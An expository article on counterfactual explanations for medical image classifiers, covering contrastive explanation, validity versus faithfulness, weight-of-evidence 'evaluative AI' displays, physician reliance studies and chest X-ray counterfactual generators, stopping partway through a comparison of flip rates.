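# What-if explanations for medical image models: picturing a clinician's hypothesis and testing whether the picture is faithful

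## What a what-if explanation of a medical image model is

A what-if explanation, or counterfactual explanation, shows how a model's input would have to differ for its output to change. In medical imaging, the input is a scan and the model is usually a *classifier*, a neural network that turns the scan into a score for each diagnosis. Such classifiers match expert physicians on some tasks, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, but they output a label and a score without reasons. Many explanation methods colour in the regions of the scan that contributed to the score. What-if methods produce a *counterfactual image*, an altered version of the patient's scan that the same classifier gives a different diagnosis or score.

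*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed what-if explanations for automated decisions about people under European data-protection law, before they were used on scans. Each explanation is a sentence that states which values led to a person's score and how different values would have led to another score. Such a sentence is easy to read when the variables are income and age. Scans are harder because they have hundreds of thousands of pixels, an altered scan may differ from the original in most of them, and the reader has to judge by eye which differences matter.

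### Three questions about one X-ray

Suppose a clinician looking at a breathless patient's chest X-ray suspects a pleural effusion, a collection of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. On an upright film, the fluid tends to fill in the sharp angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The hospital's classifier outputs "no effusion". The diagnosis she suspects, effusion, is the *hypothesis class*.

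A clinician might ask what in this X-ray supports effusion and what counts against it. An answer to this evidence question leaves the image unchanged and sorts its contents, for instance by each region's weight of evidence.

She might instead ask what change to the X-ray would make the classifier output "effusion". This is a question about the model, so the answer need not be medical. If the classifier reacts to the grainy look of films from portable scanners, adding grain is the right answer.

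She might instead ask how this particular patient would look with an effusion. This question is about the patient and the disease, so adding grain to the image is a wrong answer, regardless of how grain affects the classifier's output.

The model question and the patient question are easy to confuse because an altered X-ray can answer either. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, keep the two separate. They treat the counterfactual image as an audit of one classifier, and point out that a small alteration with no pathology in it may be exactly what the audit should expose. Other work often separates the questions less clearly. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, open with the patient question (what would I see on this brain MRI if the patient had disease X?), but their method follows the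 classifier's learned boundary, so it answers the model question. The two answers coincide if the classifier has learned the disease well, but whether it has is usually what the clinician is trying to find out.

### Contrast, and what a heat map leaves out

Her questions all compare one diagnosis with another. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, holds that when people ask for an explanation, they usually want to know "why P rather than Q?" and seldom just "why P?", even if they leave Q unspoken. P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what they had expected (the foil). He had reached that view in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His example is a classifier that labels a picture of a bird "crow". A full explanation would list beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Most of that list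 doesn't help a user who wonders why the label is crow rather than magpie, since a magpie has a beak and feathers too. The useful answer is that a magpie has white colouring and a larger wingspan.

The example follows the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, under which an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller recounts an objection from Temple, who argued that the contrast adds nothing because "why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary question about the compound fact "P and not Q". Lipton replied that answering the compound question would require a complete account of P and another of not-Q, when the questioner wanted only the difference.

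For the clinician, P is "no effusion" and Q is "effusion". The answer leaves out the ribs and the upper lungs if they would look the same with or without an effusion. If she had suspected a collapsed lung instead, the same X-ray and output would need a different answer. MYCIN, an early medical expert system for identifying bacteria, let users ask such questions by entering "Why didn't you do X?"

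A heat map cannot represent the foil. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods in radiology, traces gradients (the sensitivity of the score to small changes) back from one class to a late layer of the network and overlays the result on the scan as a coarse patch of colour. Chowdhury and colleagues note that such maps tend to mark similar regions for similar classes, so a map for effusion and one for pneumonia could both highlight the lung base. The patch also doesn't show whether the lung base would need to be whiter, smoother or wider for the output to change. When the output is "no effusion", there may be no fluid for the map to highlight.

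Other methods cover a region with black, grey or blur and measure how far the classifier's score drops. White, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, object that this compares the region with an uninformative patch, when the question was how effusion differs from health. A black square can also make the whole image unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Heat maps do have the advantage over most counterfactual images that they come from the classifier alone, without a second model.

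### How a system finds a counterfactual image

Write x for the patient's X-ray, f for the classifier and t for the hypothesis class. Inside f, the early layers reduce x to a list of numbers h, its features, and the last layer computes a score w·h + b for each diagnosis, with separate weights w and b for each. The classifier outputs the diagnosis with the highest score. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the output switches. Between "no effusion" (s) and "effusion" (t) it consists of the images for which the two scores are equal:

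(w_t − w_s)·h + (b_t − b_s) = 0

A counterfactual image x′ lies on the far side of this boundary. The usual recipe looks for the nearest such image that still resembles a scan:

minimise over x′:  λ · L(f(x′), t) + d(x, x′) + μ · R(x′)

L is a loss that is large when the output is far from t, d measures how far x′ has moved from x, and R penalises images that do not look real. The weights λ and μ set the relative importance of the terms. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell used the first two terms, with the squared error as the loss. They solved for x′, raised λ, and repeated this until the output was close enough to the target. They had no realism term, but they saw that images would need something like one, arguing that a counterfactual has to come from a possible world as well as a nearby one. A barely perceptible change to a photograph can flip a classifier's output, apparently because the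 altered photograph lies slightly outside the space of real images.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write that requirement as a constraint, x′ ∈ M, where M is the data manifold, the small set of images that could be genuine among all possible arrangements of pixels. Nobody has a formula for M. In practice a *generator* stands in for it, a second network that has learned from many real scans to produce new ones. In the common design it compresses an image into a list of numbers z and redraws an image G(z) from the list; *latent space* is the space of all such lists. The search then adjusts z and leaves the pixels to the generator:

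minimise over z:  λ · L(f(G(z)), t) + d(x, G(z))

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) treats most existing methods as variants of this objective. The objective no longer includes a realism term because the search can return only images that the generator G can produce. But if G never learned to reproduce the grain of a portable scanner, searching its latent space will not reveal that the classifier reacts to grain.

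### Validity, realism and faithfulness

An altered image has *validity* if it changes the classifier's output as intended, so that f(x′) = t. It has *realism* if it resembles a genuine scan, according to experts or a statistical measure. It has *faithfulness* if the classifier's decision depends on the change it shows. Running the classifier once on the image is enough to check validity, and a panel of radiologists can judge realism. Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody knows the right explanation for ordinary clinical data. Some experimenters therefore plant a known shortcut in the data and check whether the method finds it.

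A classifier with two features shows how an image can be valid and realistic without being faithful. Let u be the amount of fluid at the lung base and v the grain from a portable scanner, each on a scale from 0 to 1. At an imaginary hospital, the sickest patients cannot leave their beds, so staff X-ray them with a portable machine, and u and v rise together. Real images therefore lie close to the line u = v. The classifier ignores u and outputs "effusion" whenever v is at least 0.5. The X-ray of the clinician's patient has u = 0.1 and v = 0.1.

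Take squared distance for d, and let R be (u′ − v′)², which is zero for images on the line of real patients. The cheapest way to change the output is to raise v′ to exactly 0.5. That leaves u′ free, and the best choice minimises (u′ − 0.1)² + μ(u′ − 0.5)², which gives

u′ = (0.1 + 0.5μ) / (1 + μ)

With μ = 0, the fluid stays at 0.1 and the picture shows only added grain. This picture is faithful, but it doesn't look like any patient the hospital has seen. The fluid rises to 0.3 with μ = 1 and to 0.46 with μ = 9. All three pictures are valid, and the last is also realistic. A clinician who sees it will notice the fluid and wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to fluid. The amount of fluid in the picture depends on μ, which the builder of the explanation system chose.

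Changing one feature at a time exposes the error. Fluid without grain (0.46, 0.1) leaves the output at "no effusion", but grain without fluid (0.1, 0.5) flips it. Something in a valid image must matter to the classifier, because the output changed, but the viewer may notice something else.

Altmeyer and colleagues define the same two properties using probability distributions. An image is plausible, their term for realistic, if it could be a draw from p(x | t), the true distribution of images with diagnosis t. It is faithful if it could be a draw from p_θ(x | t), the distribution that the classifier, with parameters θ, has learned. But these definitions apply only to the finished image, not to the change that produced it. The toy classifier has learned nothing about fluid, so its p_θ does not depend on u, and the needless fluid would not make the picture less faithful under this definition.

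Researchers disagree about how much realism to give up for faithfulness. Bender and colleagues argue that a low-quality picture that correctly shows which features the model uses is worth more than a high-quality one that does not. That seems right for the model question, but only up to a point, because the classifier will never be used on images far from any real scan, and its response to them may reveal little about its behaviour on patients. For the patient question, realism is essential. The worst case for a clinician is a picture that looks right but is unfaithful, because, as *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* observes, the clinician cannot tell it from a faithful one by inspection alone.

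### Where a visible change comes from

Suppose a system returns the patient's X-ray with a white haze added over the left lung base, and the classifier now outputs "effusion". Kelly and colleagues name three possible sources of such a change: the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's learned picture of what scans look like, and artefacts of the search. Correlations in the training data are a fourth, and should be treated separately because they can enter through either the classifier or the generator.

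If the haze comes from the classifier, the classifier's score depends on haze in that place. The clinician hopes for this origin, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is good, because the classifier may rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* gives the example of models for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) that rely on the chest drains doctors use to treat it. A faithful counterfactual image for such a model would add a drain. That image would correctly explain the model's score, even though a radiologist would find it absurd as a picture of the disease.

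The generator may also have drawn the haze because the effusions in its training data had haze. White and colleagues found evidence of this problem in the opposite direction, from disease to health. They took an X-ray to which a classifier gave a probability of 1 for effusion, and used a generative adversarial network (a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones) to produce a healthy version. The probability fell to 0. Subtracting one image from the other gives a map of everything the generator changed. They found that the regions on such maps can vary widely in their relevance to the classification, and that regions critical to it are often missing. So even a valid flip between two convincing X-rays did not identify what the classifier had used.

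Their work also complicates the one-feature-at-a-time test. Some images contain several patches, each enough on its own to bring the classifier's probability close to 1. Removing one patch then leaves the probability close to 1, even though the classifier uses that patch.

When features are correlated in the data, an edit that changes one can also change the others. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier for blond hair in celebrity portraits, where blond hair tends to go with being female and wearing heavy makeup. An edit that moves straight across the decision boundary can alter hair colour, makeup and gender at once, and the viewer cannot tell which of these changes was needed to change the classifier's output. On a chest X-ray, an edit that changes an effusion might also change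 the size of the heart, since heart failure is a common cause of effusions. In the toy example, the classifier learned its shortcut from the correlation between fluid and grain, and the same correlation then caused the realism term to add fluid to the picture.

A what-if explanation depends partly on the search method that produced it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell start each search from several random points because different starting points can lead to different answers. Altmeyer and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to more than 90% accuracy and used three methods to turn the same 9 into a 7. The classifier gave all three results a very high probability of being a 7. One was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another looked like a deliberate attack on the classifier, and the third, which came from a generator's latent space, looked like a plausible 7.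 The classifier and the starting image were the same each time, so the differences must have come from the methods.

The near-copy of the 9 is close to what researchers call an *adversarial change*, which in medical imaging means a small change without medical meaning that still flips the output. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained a generator and rewarded it for staying close to the source image, it began adding imperceptible noise that changed the classification. They had to replace that reward with one that ties distances between images to distances between the classifier's features. Using a generator doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Bender and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier's score has local irregularities even among realistic images, and that a search for the smallest change can end in one of them. They steer the search with a smoothed copy of the classifier, which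 adds another model between the clinician and the one she asked about.

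## Evidence for and against a diagnosis the clinician names

A system can answer the clinician's evidence question by listing the signs in her patient's scan and showing whether each supports or counts against the diagnosis, and how strongly. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that software for high-stakes decisions should generally work this way, and calls the approach *evaluative AI*. The clinician names a diagnosis, the software returns evidence for and against it, and she then decides or tries another diagnosis.

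### Miller's case against recommendations

Most decision-support software recommends one answer and then explains it. Miller compares such software to a friend who always has an opinion and defends it, even when unsure. Users may accept its wrong recommendations (*over-reliance*) or reject its correct ones (*under-reliance*). Miller cites experiments in which most participants hardly engaged with explanations, and others in which those who did engage became overconfident, even when the explanation contained no useful information. These results cast doubt on the expectation that showing users the reasoning will help them avoid both errors.

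He blames this partly on a loss of control. The software determines which diagnosis is discussed, so a clinician who suspects something else gets no help with her own idea. He also thinks recommendations do not fit how people decide. He describes diagnosis as a loop, following the philosopher Charles Peirce and the psychologist Gary Klein. A doctor notices something that needs explaining, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each one, and settles on the best one for now. The doctor is trying to explain the patient's symptoms. A recommendation gives her a second thing to explain, which is why the software produced that output, and the usual explanation addresses only the second.

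The criticism also applies to contrastive explanations, which Miller had defended in earlier work. When the output is "no effusion", they give reasons why effusion is the worse answer but none for thinking it might be right. A counterfactual image has the same gap, because it shows what would have to be added to the X-ray for the classifier to output "effusion" but doesn't mark any signs of fluid already there.

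Some designers hold the recommendation back until the user has committed to an answer or waited a while. Miller reports that when Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs, over-reliance fell slightly, performance did not improve significantly, and participants liked these designs least. In his view, such software still gives reasons only for its own recommendation.

Miller sketches an alternative interface for diagnosing skin lesions. The user has a dermoscopic image (a magnified photograph of the skin), a few facts about the patient and a list of seven possible diagnoses. The software puts the likely ones in bold but recommends none of them. In the sketch, these are melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage. A user who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding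 support the diagnosis, while the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it. Miller concedes that these three diagnoses are unlikely to be shortlisted together for a real lesion. The bold type can also influence the user. If the software wrongly leaves a diagnosis off the shortlist, she has a reason to skip it, much as she would after a wrong recommendation.

Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, made by people who have time to explore, so it may not suit a radiologist with a long queue of routine films. Miller also expects evaluative AI to take more mental effort, and admits that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a longitudinal clinical case study that adopts his framework, also warns that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple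 recommendation.

### What physicians do with explained advice

Miller acknowledges that the experiments behind his complaint about engagement mostly used members of the public with little at stake, but physicians can have the same problem. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) summarises an experiment that Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues published in *Radiology*. In it, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-ray cases with advice from a simulated AI assistant. The advice came with either a box around the suspicious area or a similar image from an earlier case.

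When the advice was correct, physicians reached the right diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were right in 23.6% and 26.1%, with no evidence that the type of explanation mattered in those cases. Boxes led physicians to agree with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. Every physician saw advice on every case, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how well they would have done alone, or how much of the drop from 92.8% to 23.6% the wrong advice caused.

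Because the researchers simulated the assistant, the boxes could not have been faithful to any classifier's reasoning, but physicians still agreed faster.

The benefit also depended on the physician's specialty. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the assistant's stated confidence was low, and other physicians only if it was high. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes an MIT-led dermatology study that likewise found that benefits and risks varied with the user's expertise.

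*Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares textual and visual explanations, found that correct explanations misled participants into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. An explanation can correctly describe a lesion as asymmetric even though the lesion is harmless. This is a problem for evaluative AI, because an evidence display can do no better than show accurate signs.

The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance, of which 5 reported an improvement, 6 no effect and 2 a decline. Effects on trust were also mixed, though some of the declines were appropriate because the AI was explaining wrong advice. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted the explainable AI more than conventional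 AI and were more confident in their own diagnoses when using it, though greater confidence helps patients only if the diagnosis is right.

These results support Miller's claim that explaining a recommendation does not reliably fix its problems. They do not show that evidence without a recommendation would work better, and one experiment suggests the opposite. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press article, radiologists received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for a final recommendation. Radiologists were most accurate with the step-by-step argument. However, GPT-4 chose the five diagnoses on the list, whereas Miller would want the radiologists to choose them.

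### The weight of a sign

Evaluative AI needs a number for how strongly a sign supports a diagnosis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the *weight of evidence*, a measure that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. For a diagnosis h and a sign e it is

woe(h | e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The numerator is how often the sign appears in patients with the diagnosis, and the denominator is how often it appears in patients with any of the other diagnoses under consideration. The weight is positive if the sign is more common with the diagnosis, negative if it is less common, and zero if there is no difference. By Bayes' rule, the weights add to the log odds that the diagnosis had beforehand:

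log odds after = log odds before + woe(h | e₁) + woe(h | e₂) + …

As an invented example, suppose an irregular network of pigment appears in 60% of melanomas and 15% of other lesions, and regular dots appear in 20% of melanomas and 40% of other lesions. A patient's lesion has both signs. In natural logarithms, the pigment network contributes log(0.60/0.15) = log 4 ≈ 1.39 in favour of melanoma, and the dots contribute log(0.20/0.40) = log ½ ≈ −0.69, which is evidence against it. The total is about 0.69, so on balance the evidence supports melanoma.

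Suppose that 10% of the lesions this clinic sees are melanomas, so the odds beforehand are 1 to 9. A total of 0.69 doubles them to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. The evidence supports melanoma, but the lesion is still probably something else. A reader could not tell this from a display that lists only the weights. As Le and colleagues note, picking the diagnosis with the highest total is the same as picking the most probable one only if all the diagnoses were equally probable beforehand.

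Adding the weights also assumes that the signs are independent once we know whether the lesion is a melanoma, so that seeing one sign does not change the chance of seeing another. The simple probabilistic classifier that Le and colleagues use makes this assumption. Suppose the software also lists a third sign that is the irregular network under another name. The sum then counts the network twice and multiplies the odds by 8 when it should multiply them by 2. This raises the calculated probability of melanoma to 47%, although the lesion has not changed. Signs that share a biological cause will overlap like this to some degree.

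A clinician may also think that a sign deserves less weight than the software gives it. Le and colleagues represent this by multiplying each weight by a factor γ. Their example is dense hair in a skin image, which could carry a high weight despite being medically irrelevant. A clinician who ignores the hair in effect sets its γ to 0. In the invented case, ignoring the regular dots raises the probability of melanoma to 4/13, or about 31%. Halving the weight of the pigment network instead makes the two signs cancel out, returning the probability to 10%.

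The adjusted total is the clinician's judgement and no longer describes the classifier, which still uses the hair. If the software showed only the adjusted list, the evidence would look medically sound even though the classifier's output still relied on a shortcut. A clinician who wants to know what the classifier uses also needs to see the original weights.

### From an image to a list of signs

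An image does not come with a list of signs, so Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, derive one from a neural network trained to classify skin lesions. They reduce the network's internal features to a few *concepts*, visual patterns that a person might recognise, and calculate each concept's weight of evidence for or against a diagnosis.

One version uses 12 named concepts, such as irregular streaks or a blue-whitish veil. For each concept, Le and colleagues trained a detector on 50 images with it and 50 without it, taken from a separate dataset. Another version finds eight concepts automatically. These have no names, so the web application, EvaSKan, illustrates each with a marked region in the patient's image and five marked images from the training set. The user uploads an image, selects one of seven diagnoses and gets the evidence for and against it.

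In both versions, the weight-of-evidence calculation replaces the final layer of the network. Grad-CAM and similar methods explain a decision after the classifier has made it, whereas this model decides by summing the weights, so the listed evidence is what it uses. This advantage has two limits. The evidence is faithful to the rebuilt model, but the original network may have relied on features that the concepts leave out. The names of the concepts also depend on how accurate the detectors are, and a detector that learned "irregular streaks" from 100 images may respond to something that tends to accompany streaks.

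Le and colleagues compared accuracy on 140 test images, 20 for each diagnosis. With the best of three networks, the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) was 80.3 for the original model, 80.6 with eight unnamed concepts and 79.5 with the named ones. With another network, the named concepts lowered the score from 77.1 to 73.1. Le and colleagues interpret the comparable scores as a sign that the evidence is accurate. That seems too strong, because a model can reach the right diagnosis using concepts that are wrongly named.

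The training data are also a problem because they include 1,000 samples of each diagnosis, to stop common lesions from dominating. The model therefore in effect starts every diagnosis at a probability of one in seven. The invented lesion above would then have a 25% probability of being a melanoma, compared with 18% at the clinic. Balancing the data also alters the weights, because "not melanoma" becomes an equal mixture of the six other diagnoses. For example, a sign might be common in dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, but rare in ordinary moles. The model would underestimate how strongly that sign supports melanoma, because dermatofibromas are far rarer than moles in a clinic.

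### Experiments with house prices

Le and colleagues left testing EvaSKan with dermatologists to future work. Their user experiments tested weights of evidence on house prices, with members of the public rather than clinicians. In the main experiment, 302 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, using six features such as age and location. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

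Each participant used one of three displays. The first gave the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. The second gave the same evidence without the recommendation. The third gave evidence for and against all three prices, also without a recommendation. The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the probability a participant gave and the outcome, so confidence improves the score only when the participant is right.

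| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence only, recommendation hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time taken (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing evidence for all three prices gave the best Brier score, by a small but statistically significant margin, and took participants no longer than the other displays. Participants who saw this evidence accepted the model's wrong answers much less often than those who saw a recommendation, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

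Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy. Compared with the recommendation, the full evidence reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6. If those rates held for a more accurate model, the recommendation would lead to fewer errors once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. This estimate favours the evidence, because it assumes that every avoided agreement with a wrong answer became a correct answer. Le and colleagues' model was right half the time, which favours any display that makes people agree with it less.

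In a smaller experiment, 95 other people made the same judgements and explained them in writing. Those with evidence for all three prices referred to the evidence more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one house the evidence was entirely positive for "medium" and strongly negative for "high", and everyone chose "medium" although the correct answer was "high". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence and have no solution yet.

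They expect experts to behave differently from lay people. Even repeating the study with dermatologists would leave part of the clinical question unanswered. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task miss important ways a tool does or does not benefit clinicians, and they call for studies that resemble real clinical work.

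### Letting the clinician correct the evidence

In EvaSKan, a clinician who thinks the software has misread a sign can only disregard that reading. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a skin-cancer prototype that lets her correct it. The classifier is a *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts dermoscopic signs and then works out the diagnosis from them. A Grad-CAM heat map shows where in the image it found each sign. If the clinician changes a predicted sign, the software recalculates the diagnoses. She can also mark a suspicious region, and the software proposes signs that the region may contain.

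The software builds its shortlist by conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of diagnoses large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. The clinician can drag other diagnoses into the list. Next to each diagnosis, the display separates supporting signs from contradicting ones and shows which she has confirmed and which she has not checked. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the software suggests melanoma only after the user corrects the evidence.

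A correction is also a small what-if test, because changing one sign while the others stay fixed shows exactly how the diagnosis depends on it. The toy classifier was tested in a similar way, by changing fluid and grain one at a time. The test covers only the step from signs to diagnosis. For the step from pixels to signs, the clinician has only the heat map, which cannot show whether the model recognised streaks or something near them. Zheng and colleagues present the prototype as a proof of concept, and a study of dermatologists is still to come.

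### Does naming a diagnosis invite confirmation bias?

A clinician who names a diagnosis, asks what supports it and edits the signs could convince herself of it through *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an observation study of AI support for cancer staging, hints at how this might happen. In interviews, one type of explanation increased confidence in the AI when it matched what the radiologist had already seen, and reduced it when it exposed the AI's errors. That is sensible as long as the radiologist and the AI make different mistakes. If both have misread the same spot, the match makes the error harder to notice.

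Miller replies that evaluative AI also shows the evidence against the named diagnosis, and the evidence for and against the alternatives, whereas a generated picture of the named disease would show only one side. He cites Jenny Rudolph's study of anaesthesiology residents, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The residents who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. On this account, a clinician can start from a hypothesis as long as they then try to refute it.

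The formula does not favour the diagnosis she asks about. With only two diagnoses, their weights are equal and opposite, so she gets the same information whichever she names. With three or more, she can be misled if she asks about only one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a sign appears in 60% of melanomas, 60% of basal cell carcinomas and 5% of moles, and that all three are equally likely. If she asks about melanoma, the software compares 60% with the 32.5% average for the other two and reports support, with a weight of 0.61. The weight for basal cell carcinoma is also 0.61, so the sign cannot distinguish the two cancers, but she will see this only if she asks about both.

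Whether Miller's reply holds therefore depends on the display. EvaSKan shows the evidence for the selected diagnosis, and users have to ask about the other diagnoses themselves, which biased users are the least likely to do. The prototype by Zheng and colleagues puts supporting and contradicting signs next to every diagnosis on the list, which is closer to what Miller has in mind. A clinician can still see the contradicting signs and give them too little weight.

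Neither system's designers have tested whether clinicians who start from a wrong diagnosis abandon it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decisions in medical emergencies, has much of the design such a test would need. Its 35 participants each worked through 12 patient vignettes: three without AI support, three with information assembled by a simulated AI, and six with that information plus recommendations, some deliberately wrong. A further condition could ask physicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing evidence for and against it. Comparing how many then gave up a wrong diagnosis with how many gave up a right one would show whether the contrary evidence helps physicians.

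## Chest X-rays that change step by step towards a diagnosis

A list of signs can show a clinician that a large heart supports her diagnosis, but not how much larger the heart would have to be for the classifier to give the same diagnosis. In 2021 and 2022, three research groups published systems that redraw the patient's own chest X-ray to show such a change. All three are early work. Their images were smaller than a clinical X-ray, and the readers who evaluated them were either few or mostly non-experts.

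### A control for the classifier's score

In *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022) let the user pick a target score c between 0 and 1, and the system returns an X-ray x_c that the classifier f should score at about c. Raising c in steps produces a series of X-rays of one patient that crosses the decision boundary.

The classifier, trained on about 198,000 frontal X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR dataset, outputs a probability for each of 14 findings. Three of these findings have separate explainers: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion and oedema (here, fluid in the lung tissue). Given one X-ray with the finding and one without, the classifier scores the one with the finding higher 87% of the time for cardiomegaly, 95% for effusion and 91% for oedema.

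Each explainer has an encoder E, which compresses the X-ray into 1,024 numbers, and a generator G, which redraws it from those numbers and c:

x_c = G(E(x), c)

This explainer is trained once and then produces each image in a single pass, whereas methods that search a latent space must run a new search for every patient.

The control sets the classifier's confidence, not the severity of the disease. Singla and colleagues label X-rays with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 "mild", but a classifier can be unsure about a severe case and certain about a slight one. A recent review, *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, also cautions that counterfactual images probe a model's decision boundary and do not establish what would happen to the patient.

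### The three training losses

Training adjusts the encoder and generator to minimise a weighted sum of three losses, while a discriminator, the opposing network in a generative adversarial network (GAN), learns to maximise its part of the sum:

λ₁ · L_GAN + λ₂ · L_f + λ₃ · L_rec

The term L_GAN enforces *data consistency*, meaning that x_c should look like a real chest X-ray. The discriminator receives both the image and c, so it learns to detect whether the image resembles real X-rays with that score.

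This type of discriminator needs a fixed number of conditions, so Singla and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins. More bins would give a smoother series, but every training batch has to contain a balanced mix of all the bins, and the memory of the graphics processor limits the size of a batch. They chose the largest number of bins that trained stably. The discriminator also has to learn that the bins have an order. Its score for bin n is therefore a sum over all the lower bins:

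r(c = n | x) = Σ_{i<n} v_i · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of features the discriminator extracts from the image, and v_i is a list of weights it learns for bin i. Moving from bin 6 to bin 7 adds one term to the sum and leaves the others unchanged, so neighbouring bins have similar requirements.

The term L_f enforces *classifier consistency*, meaning that f(x_c) should be close to c. It includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single finding, where the classifier outputs p, it is

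p log(p/c) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − c))

Suppose the user asks for c = 0.8. An image that scores 0.7 gets a penalty of only 0.03 (using natural logarithms), whereas one that scores 0.3 gets 0.58. The penalty reaches the generator through the classifier's gradients, and the classifier stays fixed.

The term L_rec enforces *self-consistency*. The explainer should return the original X-ray if the user sets c to the score that the X-ray already has, or changes c and then changes it back. Without this requirement, the generator could return a convincing X-ray of a different patient.

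Of these requirements, only the divergence ties the picture directly to the classifier. The discriminator compares the picture with real X-rays that have a similar score, and it can use anything those X-rays have in common, including features the classifier ignores. At the imaginary hospital, the discriminator would therefore push the generator to add needless fluid along with the grain, as the realism term did in the earlier example.

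### Keeping the pacemaker in the picture

A generator that works from a compressed image tends to lose small or unusual details. A pacemaker covers few pixels and most patients do not have one, so leaving it out adds little to the average pixel error. But radiologists may think an X-ray without the pacemaker belongs to another patient, or conclude that removing the device changed the diagnosis.

Singla and colleagues therefore changed how L_rec measures error. A segmentation network divides the X-ray into heart, lungs and background, and the loss averages the error within each region, so a small region counts as much as a large one. An object detector finds devices in the original and checks the same places in the reconstruction. Any drop in the probability of a device adds to the loss.

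With this protection, the detector still found the pacemaker in 52% of the altered X-rays, compared with 40% when the loss was plain pixel error. For other hardware, the figures were 63% and 32%. Almost half of the pacemakers still vanished, though the exact share is uncertain because the detector was 80% accurate.

A viewer who sees a pacemaker fade as the heart shrinks might suspect that the classifier uses the pacemaker as a shortcut. Singla and colleagues tested this on 300 X-rays that the classifier had labelled as cardiomegaly, all from patients with pacemakers. They painted out the device, filled the gap from its surroundings and ran the classifier again. The score changed by only 0.03 on average, so for this classifier and finding, the fading pacemaker mostly comes from the generator. The device could still have mattered for a few patients, because 0.03 is an average.

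### What a high flip rate shows

The altered X-rays changed the classifier's decision in 91% of cases for cardiomegaly, 97% for effusion and 98% for oedema. Singla and colleagues compared these rates with those of two other methods. CycleGAN learns to translate images between two collections, here X-rays with very high and very low scores, but its training does not use the classifier. It changed the decision in 43%, 49% and 57% of cases, respectively. xGEM, which searches a generator's latent space for an image that the classifier scores differently, changed it in 91%, 97% and 66%.

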